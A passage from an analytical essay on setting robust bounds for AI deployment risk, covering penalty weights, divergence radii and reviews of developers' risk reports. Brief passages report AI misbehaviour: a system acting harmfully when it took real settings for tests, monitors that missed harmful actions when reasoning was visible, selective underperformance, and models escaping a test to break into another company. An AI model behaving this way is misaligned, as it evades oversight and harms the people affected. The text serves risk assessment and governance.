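Better elicitation can also weaken the case for a pessimistic model. If the developer fine-tunes the system on examples from the test and its success rate rises only from 20% to 22%, keeping 40% in *Q* becomes hard to justify. Replacing it with 22% lowers the robust loss from 41.2 to 22.9. The developer would still have to defend the assumptions behind fine-tuning, especially if the system is capable enough to underperform selectively. This is hardest for harm that a system causes on its own, where Barnett and Thiergart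 see no current way to justify assuming full elicitation.

Fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem in the Mythos 5 incident, which was about how the system tended to behave, not how capable it was. A structured model of that risk would need to include how often the system treats real surroundings as simulated and how often it then acts harmfully. Logs of real use could help estimate both rates, but analysts should not rely on the system's own account. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the system's written reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning.

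## Choosing how far to distrust the models

Once somebody has described an error, an analyst can add a model of it to *Q*, but the penalty weight λ has to cover the errors that nobody has described. For an incident with a modelled probability of 0.1% and a loss of 100, lowering λ from 100 to 5 raises the robust loss from 0.17 to 65.5. The axioms allow any λ in this range, so the developer needs another reason to pick one.

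### Why λ does not carry over from small losses to large ones

Relative entropy has no units. The criterion multiplies it by λ and adds the result to an expected utility, so λ is in units of utility. A developer who switches from counting losses in thousands of dollars to dollars has to multiply λ by 1,000.

A harder problem is that a developer can learn almost nothing about its λ from its decisions about small losses. Suppose it tries to estimate λ from how it handles minor faults with a loss of 10, then applies that value to an incident with a loss of 1,000. Both have a modelled probability of 0.1%.

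| Loss | Expected loss | Robust loss at λ = 200 | Robust loss at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 27.5 | 862 |

The two values of λ give nearly the same result in the first row, but their results differ by a factor of 31 in the second. A small mistake in judging the developer's attitude to minor faults would therefore greatly change how the developer treats a catastrophe.

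It is also debatable whether λ should stay the same from one problem to the next. In the theorem of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the penalty describes a person's attitude, so it applies to every act that person considers. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) compare two model economies, one of which has a slow-moving component in its growth. The same penalty weight leads to a larger distortion in that economy, and its worst-case model is easier to distinguish from the original using data. They argue that the weight should stay fixed if it expresses a taste for safety, but that if it expresses doubt about a model, it should change with how easily data could expose the model's errors. The second reading suits a developer that has to justify its caution to outsiders, who have no reason to care about its tastes.

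### Fixing a radius instead

A developer can avoid the units problem by fixing a distance. It chooses a radius η, measured in nats, and takes the worst expected loss over every distribution within η of *Q*. For a single structured model, this worst case is

worst expected loss = min over λ of { robust loss at λ + λη }.

The expression in brackets is the earlier guarantee with η in place of the unknown distance. Fixing the radius therefore means using whichever λ gives the tightest guarantee at that distance. If there are several structured models, the developer repeats this for each one and keeps the highest result.

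For the incident with a modelled probability of 0.1%, the results are as follows.

| Radius η (nats) | Highest probability allowed | Matching λ, loss of 100 | Matching λ, loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 47 | 4,700 |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 27 | 2,700 |
| 0.5 | 12.7% | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 22% | 18 | 1,800 |

The probabilities in the second column do not depend on the size of the loss, so people can discuss the radius without first agreeing on how bad the incident would be. The table also shows that a hundredfold increase in the radius lowers the matching λ by a factor of less than three.

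Watson and Holmes (2016), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, note that the matching λ also depends on the act, so a fixed radius and a fixed λ can rank the same two acts differently. Suppose one release plan carries the 0.1% chance of losing 100, and a second carries a 10% chance of losing 10. With a radius of 0.1 nats, the worst expected losses are 3.7 for the first plan and 2.6 for the second, so the developer prefers the second. With λ at 27, the robust losses are 1.0 and 1.2, so the developer prefers the first.

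The 2025 theorem supports only the fixed λ. A fixed radius puts no penalty on the distributions inside it, while subjective *Q*-coherence requires a positive penalty on every distribution outside *Q* and its mixtures. This matters less to a developer who only wants to publish a bound, because the bound can be calculated without relying on any axioms. The radius is the better choice for that purpose because it directly specifies how wrong the models could be.

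### Alternatives that the data could not have ruled out

In their work on asset prices, Anderson and colleagues decide how far to distrust a model by asking which alternatives the available data could have ruled out. They start with a trial value of the penalty weight and work out the worst-case model it implies. They then imagine a statistician who considers the original and worst-case models equally likely, sees a realistic amount of data, and picks the model that makes the data more probable. If the statistician would often be wrong, the worst-case model is reasonable to fear. The weight is too low if the statistician would almost always be right, because the data would already have exposed an error that large.

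In the simplest example from Anderson and colleagues, the record covers 200 quarters, and the worst-case model lowers the average of a random shock. If the shift is 0.1 standard deviations per quarter, the statistician picks the wrong model 24% of the time. The error rate falls to 8% for a shift of 0.2 and to 0.2% for a shift of 0.4. They conclude that shifts somewhat below 0.2 are hard to detect and that a shift of 0.4 is easy to detect. The three shifts correspond to relative entropies of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.08 nats per quarter.

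We can apply the same procedure to an AI system's test results. If the system's true failure rate is *p*, the distance from that rate to a trial with no failure is −ln(1 − *p*) nats, and the chance that *n* trials all pass without failure is *e*^(−*n* × distance). Setting that chance to 5% gives a distance of about 3/*n* nats, which corresponds to the familiar 3/*n* rule for bounding a failure rate. For 300 trials the radius is 0.01 nats, so if a model's estimate of the failure rate is 0.1%, we have to allow for a rate of 0.8%.

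That is close to the 1% that 300 clean trials allow. The figures differ slightly because the rule measures relative entropy from the data to the failure rate, while the criterion measures it from the alternative to the model. The statistician in the story would confuse failure rates of 0.1% and 0.8% about 17% of the time after 300 trials, so it is reasonable to worry about 0.8%. The method adds little to the elementary rule for one simple failure rate. It is more useful for a model with many possible outcomes, such as a distribution of losses, where no such rule exists.

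If the 300 trials are 30 prompts run ten times each, and all ten runs of a prompt always give the same result, the radius becomes 0.1 nats and the allowed failure rate becomes 3.7%.

### Changes that come after the test

Setting the radius by what the test could detect works poorly for errors that appear only after release. Suppose somebody publishes a trick a month after release that raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 5%. The new rate is 0.15 nats from the model, 15 times the radius that 300 trials justify. Had the trick been in use during the test, the testers would have seen about 15 failures, so the method treats a 5% rate as ruled out, even though the data rule it out only for the month of the test.

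Running more trials makes this worse. After 3,000 trials the radius is 0.001 nats, and the published trick is about 150 times that far away. Anderson and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the same process produces the past record and the future, which is a stronger assumption for a newly released AI system than for an economy with 50 years of data. They describe detection as "only one way to discipline robustness" and expect worries about misspecification to matter most where large shocks are rare.

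A radius that stays fixed as data accumulate can also mislead. Robert and Rousseau (2016) make this point in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, a published comment on Watson and Holmes. Watson and Holmes draw their radius around the posterior, the distribution that expresses what an analyst believes about an unknown quantity after seeing the data. With a large data set the posterior is very narrow, so the distributions near it are narrow too, and the analyst gets what Robert and Rousseau call a "fake impression of robustness".

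In the earlier example, a system succeeds at 20% of attacks in a test but would succeed at 40% with better elicitation. A radius of half a nat around the posterior lets the average success rate rise by one posterior standard deviation, to 24% after 100 trials but only 20.4% after 10,000. The allowance for error therefore shrinks with more trials, even though the elicitation is no better. A developer can avoid this by measuring distance between distributions of outcomes, as the robust criterion does here, rather than between beliefs about the success rate.

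Another comment in the same discussion, *Selection of KL neighbourhood in robust Bayesian inference* (2016), notes that the posterior inherits errors from both the data model and the prior. A single radius around the posterior has to cover both. Hansen and Sargent prefer to penalize doubts about the model and doubts about the prior separately.

The 3/*n* radius is best treated as a minimum. A developer who uses a smaller one is claiming to know more than the test could have shown. The radius needs to be larger to allow for anything that could change after the test, and the size of that increase has to be based on other evidence.

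### Past errors

One way to set the radius is to use the developer's own record. For each earlier release, the developer compares the failure rate it predicted with the rate in its logs and converts the gap to nats. A prediction of 0.1% was off by 0.004 nats if the real rate was 0.5%, and by 0.041 nats if it was 2%. As with the margin for rare-failure forecasts, the largest of 19 such gaps is a radius with 95% confidence if the next release is like another draw from the same pool. Unlike a radius based on detectability, this one accounts for changes after the test, because the logs include them.

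Few developers have 19 comparisons. METR's projection for OpenAI supplies one, and its result depended on how METR scored cheating. The method also assumes that errors measured in nats carry over from past predictions to new ones. If the largest past error was a prediction of 0.1% when the actual figure was 2%, the same radius raises a new prediction of 1% to 5%. An analyst who assumed that errors carry over as multiples would raise it twentyfold, to 20%. The choice between these assumptions depends on which kind of error is more stable, and that can't be determined from a short record.

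A model's past errors in predicting one kind of harm may be a poor guide to its errors in predicting another. Grünwald (2016), in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses*, stresses that a wrong model can be adequate for one prediction and grossly inadequate for another. A model that predicts rude replies well might predict cyberattacks badly, so the developer should keep a separate record of prediction errors for each kind of harm.

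Lanzani's 2025 rule for adjusting λ and Blanchet and Murthy's distance limit for rainfall also need a long record of past data.

### Expert judgement

Where there is no record, somebody has to choose the radius by judgement. Robert and Rousseau doubt that anyone can set it directly in nats, because a set of distributions within a given relative entropy is too abstract for intuition. Watson and Holmes agree that calibration "remains an open problem" and mention a 1989 proposal to express each distance as the bias of a coin. On that scale, a radius of 0.01 nats around a fair coin includes coins with a probability of heads as high as 57%, and a radius of 0.1 nats includes coins with a probability as high as 72%.

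The coin comparison makes these distances seem harmless, which is misleading for rare events. Mistaking a coin that lands heads 57% of the time for a fair one is a minor error, but the same 0.01 nats allows a harm with a modeled probability of 0.1% to have a true probability of about 0.8%. A better approach is to ask experts how likely the harm itself could be. If they say its probability could plausibly be as high as 5% when the model's estimate is 0.1%, the radius is 0.15 nats. If they say 10%, it is 0.37 nats. Robert and Rousseau suggest something similar, setting limits on a quantity that people understand and building the set of distributions from those limits.

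Watson and Holmes also propose looking at the tilted distribution. An analyst who has simulated many outcomes can check how much probability the tilting has moved onto the worst few. In their example on breast cancer screening, moving 2%, 5% and 10% of the probability corresponds to about 0.008, 0.08 and 0.3 nats. As an outer limit, they suggest the radius at which 1% of the simulated outcomes carry 99% of the probability, which is 4.5 nats. At that radius, the 0.1% incident could have a probability of 73%, and no release with a serious downside would pass. In their comment, *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn that if the set of possible errors is too large, little of value remains to say about the decision.

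### Reporting where the decision flips

A developer can also leave λ and η open and report the value at which its preferred act changes. Watson and Holmes plot the worst expected loss of each act against the radius and find where the lines cross. In their invented example, a choice between a vaccination programme and the status quo, the status quo has a slightly lower expected loss, but its losses vary more, so vaccination has the lower worst expected loss beyond a very small radius.

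In the earlier release decision, deploying beats holding back as long as the chance of an incident is below 1%, and the highest estimate from the three models is 0.8%. The decision flips at a radius of 0.00023 nats, or at λ = 230 under the robust criterion. The developer would need about 13,000 independent trials for the 3/*n* radius to be that small. The case for deploying is therefore fragile, and readers can see this without first agreeing on how much to distrust the models.

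The best decision can change at a small radius even when little is at stake. In the screening example, Watson and Holmes compare 32 schedules, and the best one starts at age 59 and repeats every 15 months. Starting at 55 becomes better at a small radius, but the two schedules have almost the same expected loss. Watson and Holmes distinguish between the decision staying the same when the model changes and the expected loss staying the same, and a problem can have either property without the other.

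The flip point also reflects only errors in the harmful direction. As an alternative, Watson and Holmes randomly reweight the model's outcomes many times and count how often each act comes out best. Vaccination is never the act more likely to come out best under this method, although it soon becomes the best act under the worst case. The worst case seems more relevant for a developer whose mistakes would harm other people.

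A developer that wants to release an AI system and a critic that wants to stop the release both have reasons to skew these numbers. The table lists where each method can be skewed.

| Method | What it needs | How someone could bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | A count of independent trials | Count repeated tries as separate trials, or dismiss valid trials as repeats |
| Past errors | Many earlier predictions with known outcomes | Leave out bad predictions, or add ones from unrelated harms |
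| Expert judgement | Experts who can name a plausible worst probability | Choose experts with a known view |
| Flip point | A utility for every outcome | Change the utilities |

The choice of utilities is a larger weakness than it looks. If the developer values an ordinary year of deployment at 2 instead of 1, the flip radius grows more than 25-fold, from 0.00023 to 0.0062 nats, with no new evidence about safety. Trial counts are the hardest to fake, because outsiders can check the prompts. It would be sensible to fix the utilities before testing begins and to publish the 3/*n* radius, the largest past error and the flip radius side by side. If the flip radius is smaller than either of the other two, the developer has no good answer to the objection that the models are not accurate enough for this decision.

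### Which distance to use

All of these methods assume a way of measuring distance, and the choice affects rare events most. The Gini index, which is half the chi-squared distance, squares the difference between two probabilities and divides by the model's probability. It has a convenient form with a fixed radius:

worst expected loss = expected loss + √(2η × variance of the loss).

An analyst therefore needs only an average and a variance, but the formula can fail when outcomes vary widely. For example, a gamble with a 1% chance of gaining 1,000 and a 99% chance of gaining nothing can't result in a loss, yet with λ = 20 the mean-variance formula scores it at −237. With the same λ, the full criterion scores it at about +0.1, because it doesn't allow negative probabilities.

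The Wasserstein distance instead measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. To use it, someone must first decide how far apart any two outcomes are. In the table below, an incident is one unit away from no incident. Each radius is set so that a modelled probability of 0.1% becomes 0.8%, and the other rows show what the same radius does to other modelled probabilities.

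| Modelled probability | Relative entropy | Gini index | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 16.8% | 10.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.16% | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

The decision rule relies on a model's very small probabilities most when it uses the Gini index, and hardly at all when it uses the Wasserstein distance. Only the Wasserstein distance lets the rule give any weight to an event that every model rules out, such as a flaw that reaches every customer at once.

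That ability has drawbacks. If the analyst measures the distance between two outcomes by the difference in their losses, a radius of 5 adds 5 to the expected loss, provided that worse outcomes are possible. The radius is just a safety margin in units of loss, which brings back the problem of applying a value chosen for small stakes to large ones. If the analyst uses a penalty instead of a radius, the result is all or nothing. For a loss of 100, the worst case makes the incident certain at λ = 20 and leaves the model's probability unchanged at any λ above 100.

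The distances also differ in whether they meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem. Relative entropy and the Gini index both do when the developer uses them as penalties. A Rényi divergence of order 2 allows the same distributions as the Gini index when each has a suitable fixed radius. But the theorem requires a penalty to be convex in the alternative distribution, and the Rényi divergence is not, so the Gini index is the safer choice. The Wasserstein distance violates objective *Q*-coherence because it puts only a finite penalty on events that the models exclude. A developer who wants protection against such events can drop this axiom and keep the others.

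Watson and Holmes argue for relative entropy. They prove that if an analyst finds the worst-case distribution from half of the data and then updates it with the other half, only relative entropy guarantees the same answer as using all the data at once. Robert and Rousseau question why anyone should want this property, since the worst case depends on the act and makes sense only after all the data are in. A more practical advantage is that relative entropy, unlike the Gini index, adds up over independent trials, which connects a radius to a number of trials.

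Relative entropy is probably the best default for most AI evaluations, provided that analysts handle missing events separately. They can add a structured model that gives the event a positive probability, or use a simpler method described by Watson and Holmes and mix the model with a small share of another distribution. If analysts allow a 1% chance that the model is irrelevant, and assume the event would then be certain, a modelled probability of 0.1% becomes about 1.1% and a modelled zero becomes 1%. People without training in statistics can understand and dispute that 1% chance more easily than a radius in nats.

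## From a bound to a deployment decision

To decide whether to deploy an AI system, a developer has to compare the bound on expected loss with either a limit set in advance or the value of its other options. The same bound can lead to different decisions depending on which comparison the developer makes.

### A fixed limit or a comparison of options

Suppose a regulator allows an expected loss of at most 5, and the incident has a modelled probability of 0.1% and a loss of 100. If the true distribution is within 0.1 nats of the model, the expected loss is at most 3.7 and the developer may release the system. If the true distribution could be 0.5 nats away, the expected loss could reach 12.7, so the regulator would not allow the release. The decision doesn't depend on how useful the system is, so a novelty app and a system that helps design medicines would get the same answer if they carried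 the same risk. This is an advantage for people who bear the risk without sharing the benefit, because the developer can't win permission by promising more benefits.

To compare options, the developer must value the benefits of deploying. Suppose the benefit is 1, so the utility of deploying is 1 in an ordinary year and −99 in a year with an incident, as in the earlier release decision. Holding back is worth 0. A developer who trusts the model expects to lose 0.1 from incidents and deploys, for a net value of 0.9. At λ = 20 the robust loss is 2.75, which exceeds the benefit, so the developer holds back. The decision changes near λ = 27.5, where the robust loss is 1. This corresponds to a distance of 0.014 nats, and the developer would need about 210 independent trials to reduce the 3/*n* radius to that.

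When holding back is certain to be worth 0, the comparison limits the robust loss to the benefit of deploying. If the benefit were 3 instead of 1, the developer would deploy even at λ = 20. This limit depends on the developer's own estimate of the benefit, which outsiders may not trust. A regulator could sensibly use both procedures, setting a fixed limit on harm to outsiders and then comparing the options that meet it.

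### What holding back costs

Holding back deployment usually carries risks too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the skills that help AI systems break into software also help defenders repair it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. CSIS concludes that policy should avoid restricting such systems too heavily and make sure that defenders can use them before attackers do.

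The table compares deploying with three versions of holding back. In the third column, holding back causes no loss. In the fourth, defenders without the system have a 2% chance of losing 20, and in the fifth they have a 0.01% chance of losing 200. All the numbers are invented.

| λ | Deploy | Hold back, no cost | Hold back, 2% chance of losing 20 | Hold back, 0.01% chance of losing 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
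| No limit | 0.90 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.02 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0 | −0.44 | −0.06 |
| 20 | −1.75 | 0 | −0.68 | −23.3 |
| 10 | −30.4 | 0 | −1.20 | −107.9 |

With the 2% risk, holding back is still preferred at λ = 20, but the flip point falls from 27.5 to about 23.3. With the 0.01% risk, deploying is preferred in every row, although the expected loss from holding back is only 0.02. The caution axiom favours an option only if its result is certain. When both options are uncertain, a low λ favours the one with the less bad worst outcome, which can be either.

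A developer could exploit this by imagining a remote disaster that only its system can prevent. Developers therefore need to state the reasoning behind their estimates of both the downsides of holding back and the risks of deploying. Hugging Face's experience is some evidence that defenders benefit from AI, but it doesn't show that they need the public to have the same system.

Competition makes the problem harder. Suppose a rival will release a similar system anyway, and that system would cause the same incident. Holding back then carries the same 0.1% chance of losing 100, so deploying is better by 1 at every λ. This reasoning is valid if the assumptions are true, but the rival can reason the same way, and then both release. A regulator that decides for both companies can't use the argument, because its decision changes what the rival does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),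 the company's main safety policy, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Developers usually have options between full release and holding back. CSIS suggests structured access for AI systems with strong hacking skills, so that only approved users can reach them. Suppose a release to vetted defenders brings half the benefit of a full release and a tenth of the incident risk. At λ = 20 it scores 0.21, against −1.75 for a full release and 0 for holding back, assuming that holding back does no harm. The vetted release is the best of the three for any λ between about 18 and 35, so a developer who compares only the other two could miss a better option.

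### Averaging and regret

Other decision rules give the worst case less weight. Suppose the analysts add a second model to *Q*, under which the incident has a probability of 1.5%. Deploying then has an expected utility of 0.9 under the first model and −0.5 under the second, and holding back is again worth 0.

A Bayesian averages over the models and deploys if the second model's weight is below 64%. With equal weights, deploying is worth 0.2. Minimax regret uses no weights. An act's regret under a model is how much worse it does than the best act available under that model, and the rule is to pick the act whose largest regret is smallest. Deploying has a regret of 0.5 if the second model is right. Holding back has a regret of 0.9 if the first is right, because the developer gives up the benefit.

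| Rule | Deploy | Hold back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average, equal weights | 0.2 | 0 | Deploy |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 0.5 | 0.9 | Deploy |
| Max-min over the two models | −0.5 | 0 | Hold back |
| Robust criterion, λ = 20 | −22.3 | 0 | Hold back |

Minimax regret has some appeal because it always counts a missed benefit as a loss, even when holding back is perfectly safe. But its ranking of two acts can depend on whether a third is available, even if the rule doesn't pick the third. Suppose the developer could also spend the year building a defence against the attack that the second model predicts. The defence would be worth 1 if that model is right and −1 if the first is. The largest regrets are then 1.5 for deploying, 1 for holding back and 1.9 for building the defence, so the rule now picks holding back instead of deploying. A developer that wanted a particular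 answer could get it by adding or removing options.

Bayesian averaging doesn't have this problem, but someone has to choose the weights, and the method doesn't account for both models being wrong. The average probability of an incident is 0.8%, which makes this decision as fragile as the earlier release decision. A developer could instead average the models' robust scores. At λ = 20 both scores are negative, so any weights would favour holding back. The weights matter most when the developer trusts each model fairly well but can't tell which is better.

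### When all the models agree

A regulator may prefer not to choose among these rules. The mental ranking in the theory of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues puts one act above another only if that order holds under every structured model. A developer can defend such a ranking to anyone who accepts *Q*, however they weight the models.

The other person also has to accept the penalty. Suppose *Q* contains models that give the incident probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5%. With full trust, deploying scores 0.9 and 0.5, so deploying is better under both models. At λ = 20 it scores −1.75 and −10.0, so holding back is better under both. Two people who accept the same models could therefore reach opposite decisions, each supported by both models. A regulator could deal with this by asking for a ranking that holds over a range of λ.

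More often, the models disagree. The table reuses expected losses from earlier examples with a loss of 100. The first three rows come from the four curves for Claude Opus 4.6, and the last comes from the three growth rates for OpenAI's models.

| Harm | Lowest expected loss in *Q* | Highest expected loss in *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Success at a 15-minute attack | 90 | 95 |
| Success at a 100-hour attack | 11 | 22 |
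| Success at a 1,000-hour attack | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| Passing a 20-hour time horizon by April 2026 | 0.04 | 16 |

If the benefit of deploying falls between the two figures, the mental ranking doesn't settle the decision. For the 100-hour attack, this happens only when the benefit is between 11 and 22, but for the time horizon it happens across a 400-fold range of benefits. The ranking is therefore least useful far from the data, where a regulator most needs help. Adding models can widen this range but not narrow it. If each model independently had a 90% chance of favouring deployment, a set of three would disagree 27% of the time and a set of ten would disagree 65% of the time. Real models share data, so they probably disagree less often.

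Someone then has to decide what to do when the models disagree. Barnett and Thiergart propose that development of high-risk systems should stop by default unless the assumptions behind their evaluations hold with very high probability. They want developers to publish those assumptions and have outside experts review the justifications. Like the caution axiom, their proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it also assumes that stopping is safe. This assumption is more plausible for a system that could escape human control than for one that mainly helps defenders fix software.

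### Margins and thresholds in current practice

The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines thresholds with a margin. Developers who sign it define risk levels and decide in advance which ones are acceptable. The safety margin described earlier must also account for how accurate similar assessments have been and for people getting around the safeguards. Under the code, developers should also estimate when they will have a system that exceeds the highest risk level they have already reached, which they can express as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

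Company frameworks have mostly relied on thresholds too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a system that reaches its "High" level. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a system reaches a critical level. Barnett and Thiergart describe the idea behind such tests as a "safety buffer", a gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous ability. In 2024 they found the idea stated explicitly in Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's first policy, and implied in OpenAI's. They object that the warning signs and the dangerous ability might appear at the same time, leaving no buffer.

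Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a way to calculate the size of the buffer. They put danger on a single scale and use the highest level that any test detects as the estimate, so the estimate can never exceed the true level. If the tests have a constant sensitivity *r* per unit of the scale, the probability that the estimate falls short by more than *m* is *e*^(−*rm*). Setting this probability to 5% gives a buffer of about 3/*r*. With *r* = 2, the developer should act when the tests detect a level 1.5 units below the threshold.

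If the tests can't detect anything in the two units just below the threshold, the buffer has to grow to 3.5. But it is hard to know that this blind spot exists, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of the estimates will usually be hard to quantify accurately. Still, the formula is better than an unexplained margin because it lets critics argue about the sensitivity of particular tests.

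Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic changed the policy substantially in February 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the new version abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That flexibility makes it easier to take account of the downsides of holding back, but harder for outsiders to tell when the company has broken its own rule.

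The policy now relies on regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its argument about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) as a series of qualitative claims. One is that severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Four other claims support it. In two of them, such misalignment is "unlikely", and in the other two it is only "somewhat unlikely".

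Concluding "very unlikely" from the four claims is reasonable only if they are largely independent. Suppose we start from even odds, and each of the two stronger claims alone would lower the probability to 20%, while each of the two weaker ones would lower it to 35%. If the claims are independent, together they lower it to 1.8%. If all four depend on the same evidence, they lower it no further than 20%. Anthropic lists ways the argument could fail, including hidden abilities, sudden changes with scale, and systems recognising tests more often than the company believes. Any of these could weaken several of the claims at once.

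The report also has a section on the benefits of Anthropic's operating at the frontier of AI, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A decision-maker needs such information to compare options, but not to apply a fixed limit on risk.

The table matches steps in current practice with the nearest part of the robust criterion. The matches are loose because these organisations did not design their procedures around the criterion.

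| Step | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's test of gpt-oss after fine-tuning it as an attacker might | Max-min, with a pessimistic but realistic case |
| METR's use of a 20-hour ceiling after calculating 13 hours 25 minutes | A margin for misspecification |
| The safety margin in the European code | A margin for misspecification, with its size left to judgement |
| Anthropic's step from verbal claims to an overall rating | Judgement |
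| METR's step from a time horizon to a level of takeover risk | Judgement |

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's August report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), checked whether the evidence supported the new rating. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the systems had limited capabilities, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

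The reviewers' best guess that the risk is low could be right even if their method would have given a more dangerous system the same rating, but a bound requires a method that would have rated that system differently. The reason for the rating also matters for later decisions. If the risk is low because the system's capabilities are limited, the rating may not hold for the next system.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version had examples missing from the public one, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

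METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May on Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research as "very low". METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone. It was reassured partly by evidence that appeared after the system's release, such as the absence of public reports that the system had automated any key field of research. A developer doesn't have such evidence when it first decides whether to release a system.

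A third review shows that a system can cross a threshold without posing a high risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's systems in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A strict threshold rule might require action because of a plausible crossing alone, while a comparison of options would consider only how the crossing affects expected harm. An early-warning threshold is supposed to trigger action while the risk is still low, so a low risk rating is a poor reason to ignore a crossing.

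### Can an evaluation give an upper bound?

METR is willing to put bounds on risk, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capability. Their best evidence is how much a better set-up can change a result. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Researchers at Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart add that a system with partial skill at each step of a dangerous task might learn the missing parts from its instructions while working.

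The robust criterion could have covered an error of that size only with a very large allowance, because a success rate of 71% is 1.54 nats from a model that predicts 5%. The 3/*n* radius is that large only for a test with two trials, so no serious test would have justified it. If each success caused a loss of 100, the bound at λ = 20 would be 42.5 plus 30.8, or about 73, just above the true expected loss of 71. To get this bound, an analyst would have needed a reason to allow for 1.54 nats before anybody had built the better tools.

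METR's best reply is that a useful bound can be conditional. Its projection for OpenAI's systems covered six months and assumed the trend would continue. In its earlier evaluation of GPT-5, METR had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased its confidence in the measured capabilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic made conditional claims too, arguing that its low estimate of sabotage risk also applied to future systems within a stated scope.

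Better access can remove some of the conditions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said its depth of access had let it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It also argued that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than a single assessment when a system goes on sale. This approach is a strong answer to the complaint that evaluators see too little, and it also covers systems that a company uses internally before anyone else can test them.

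Barnett and Thiergart have a good reply, though. The conditions and the extra access support a claim about risk, but they don't show that testers have found everything a system can do. That matters more for a misaligned system acting on its own than for misuse, because such a system might use abilities that no tester has discovered. Training on examples can't bring out a skill if people have no examples of it. Barnett and Thiergart also argue that a misaligned system could do serious harm during training or internal use, before the final tests.

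Some people at METR share part of this doubt. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to bound the risk of losing control of AI confidently even over months, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become far more powerful. She also thinks companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. In METR's study of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible readings. METR says its researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about it, and readers who can't see the evidence can't judge which reading is best.

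The two sides are partly arguing about different claims, since METR's bounds on risk don't require a test to show the upper limit of what a system can do. A conditional bound is good enough for a decision about misuse if outsiders can check its conditions, such as whether testers had better tools than the likely attackers. For harm that a system might cause on its own, the main condition is that the testers missed no important abilities, and nobody yet knows how to check that.
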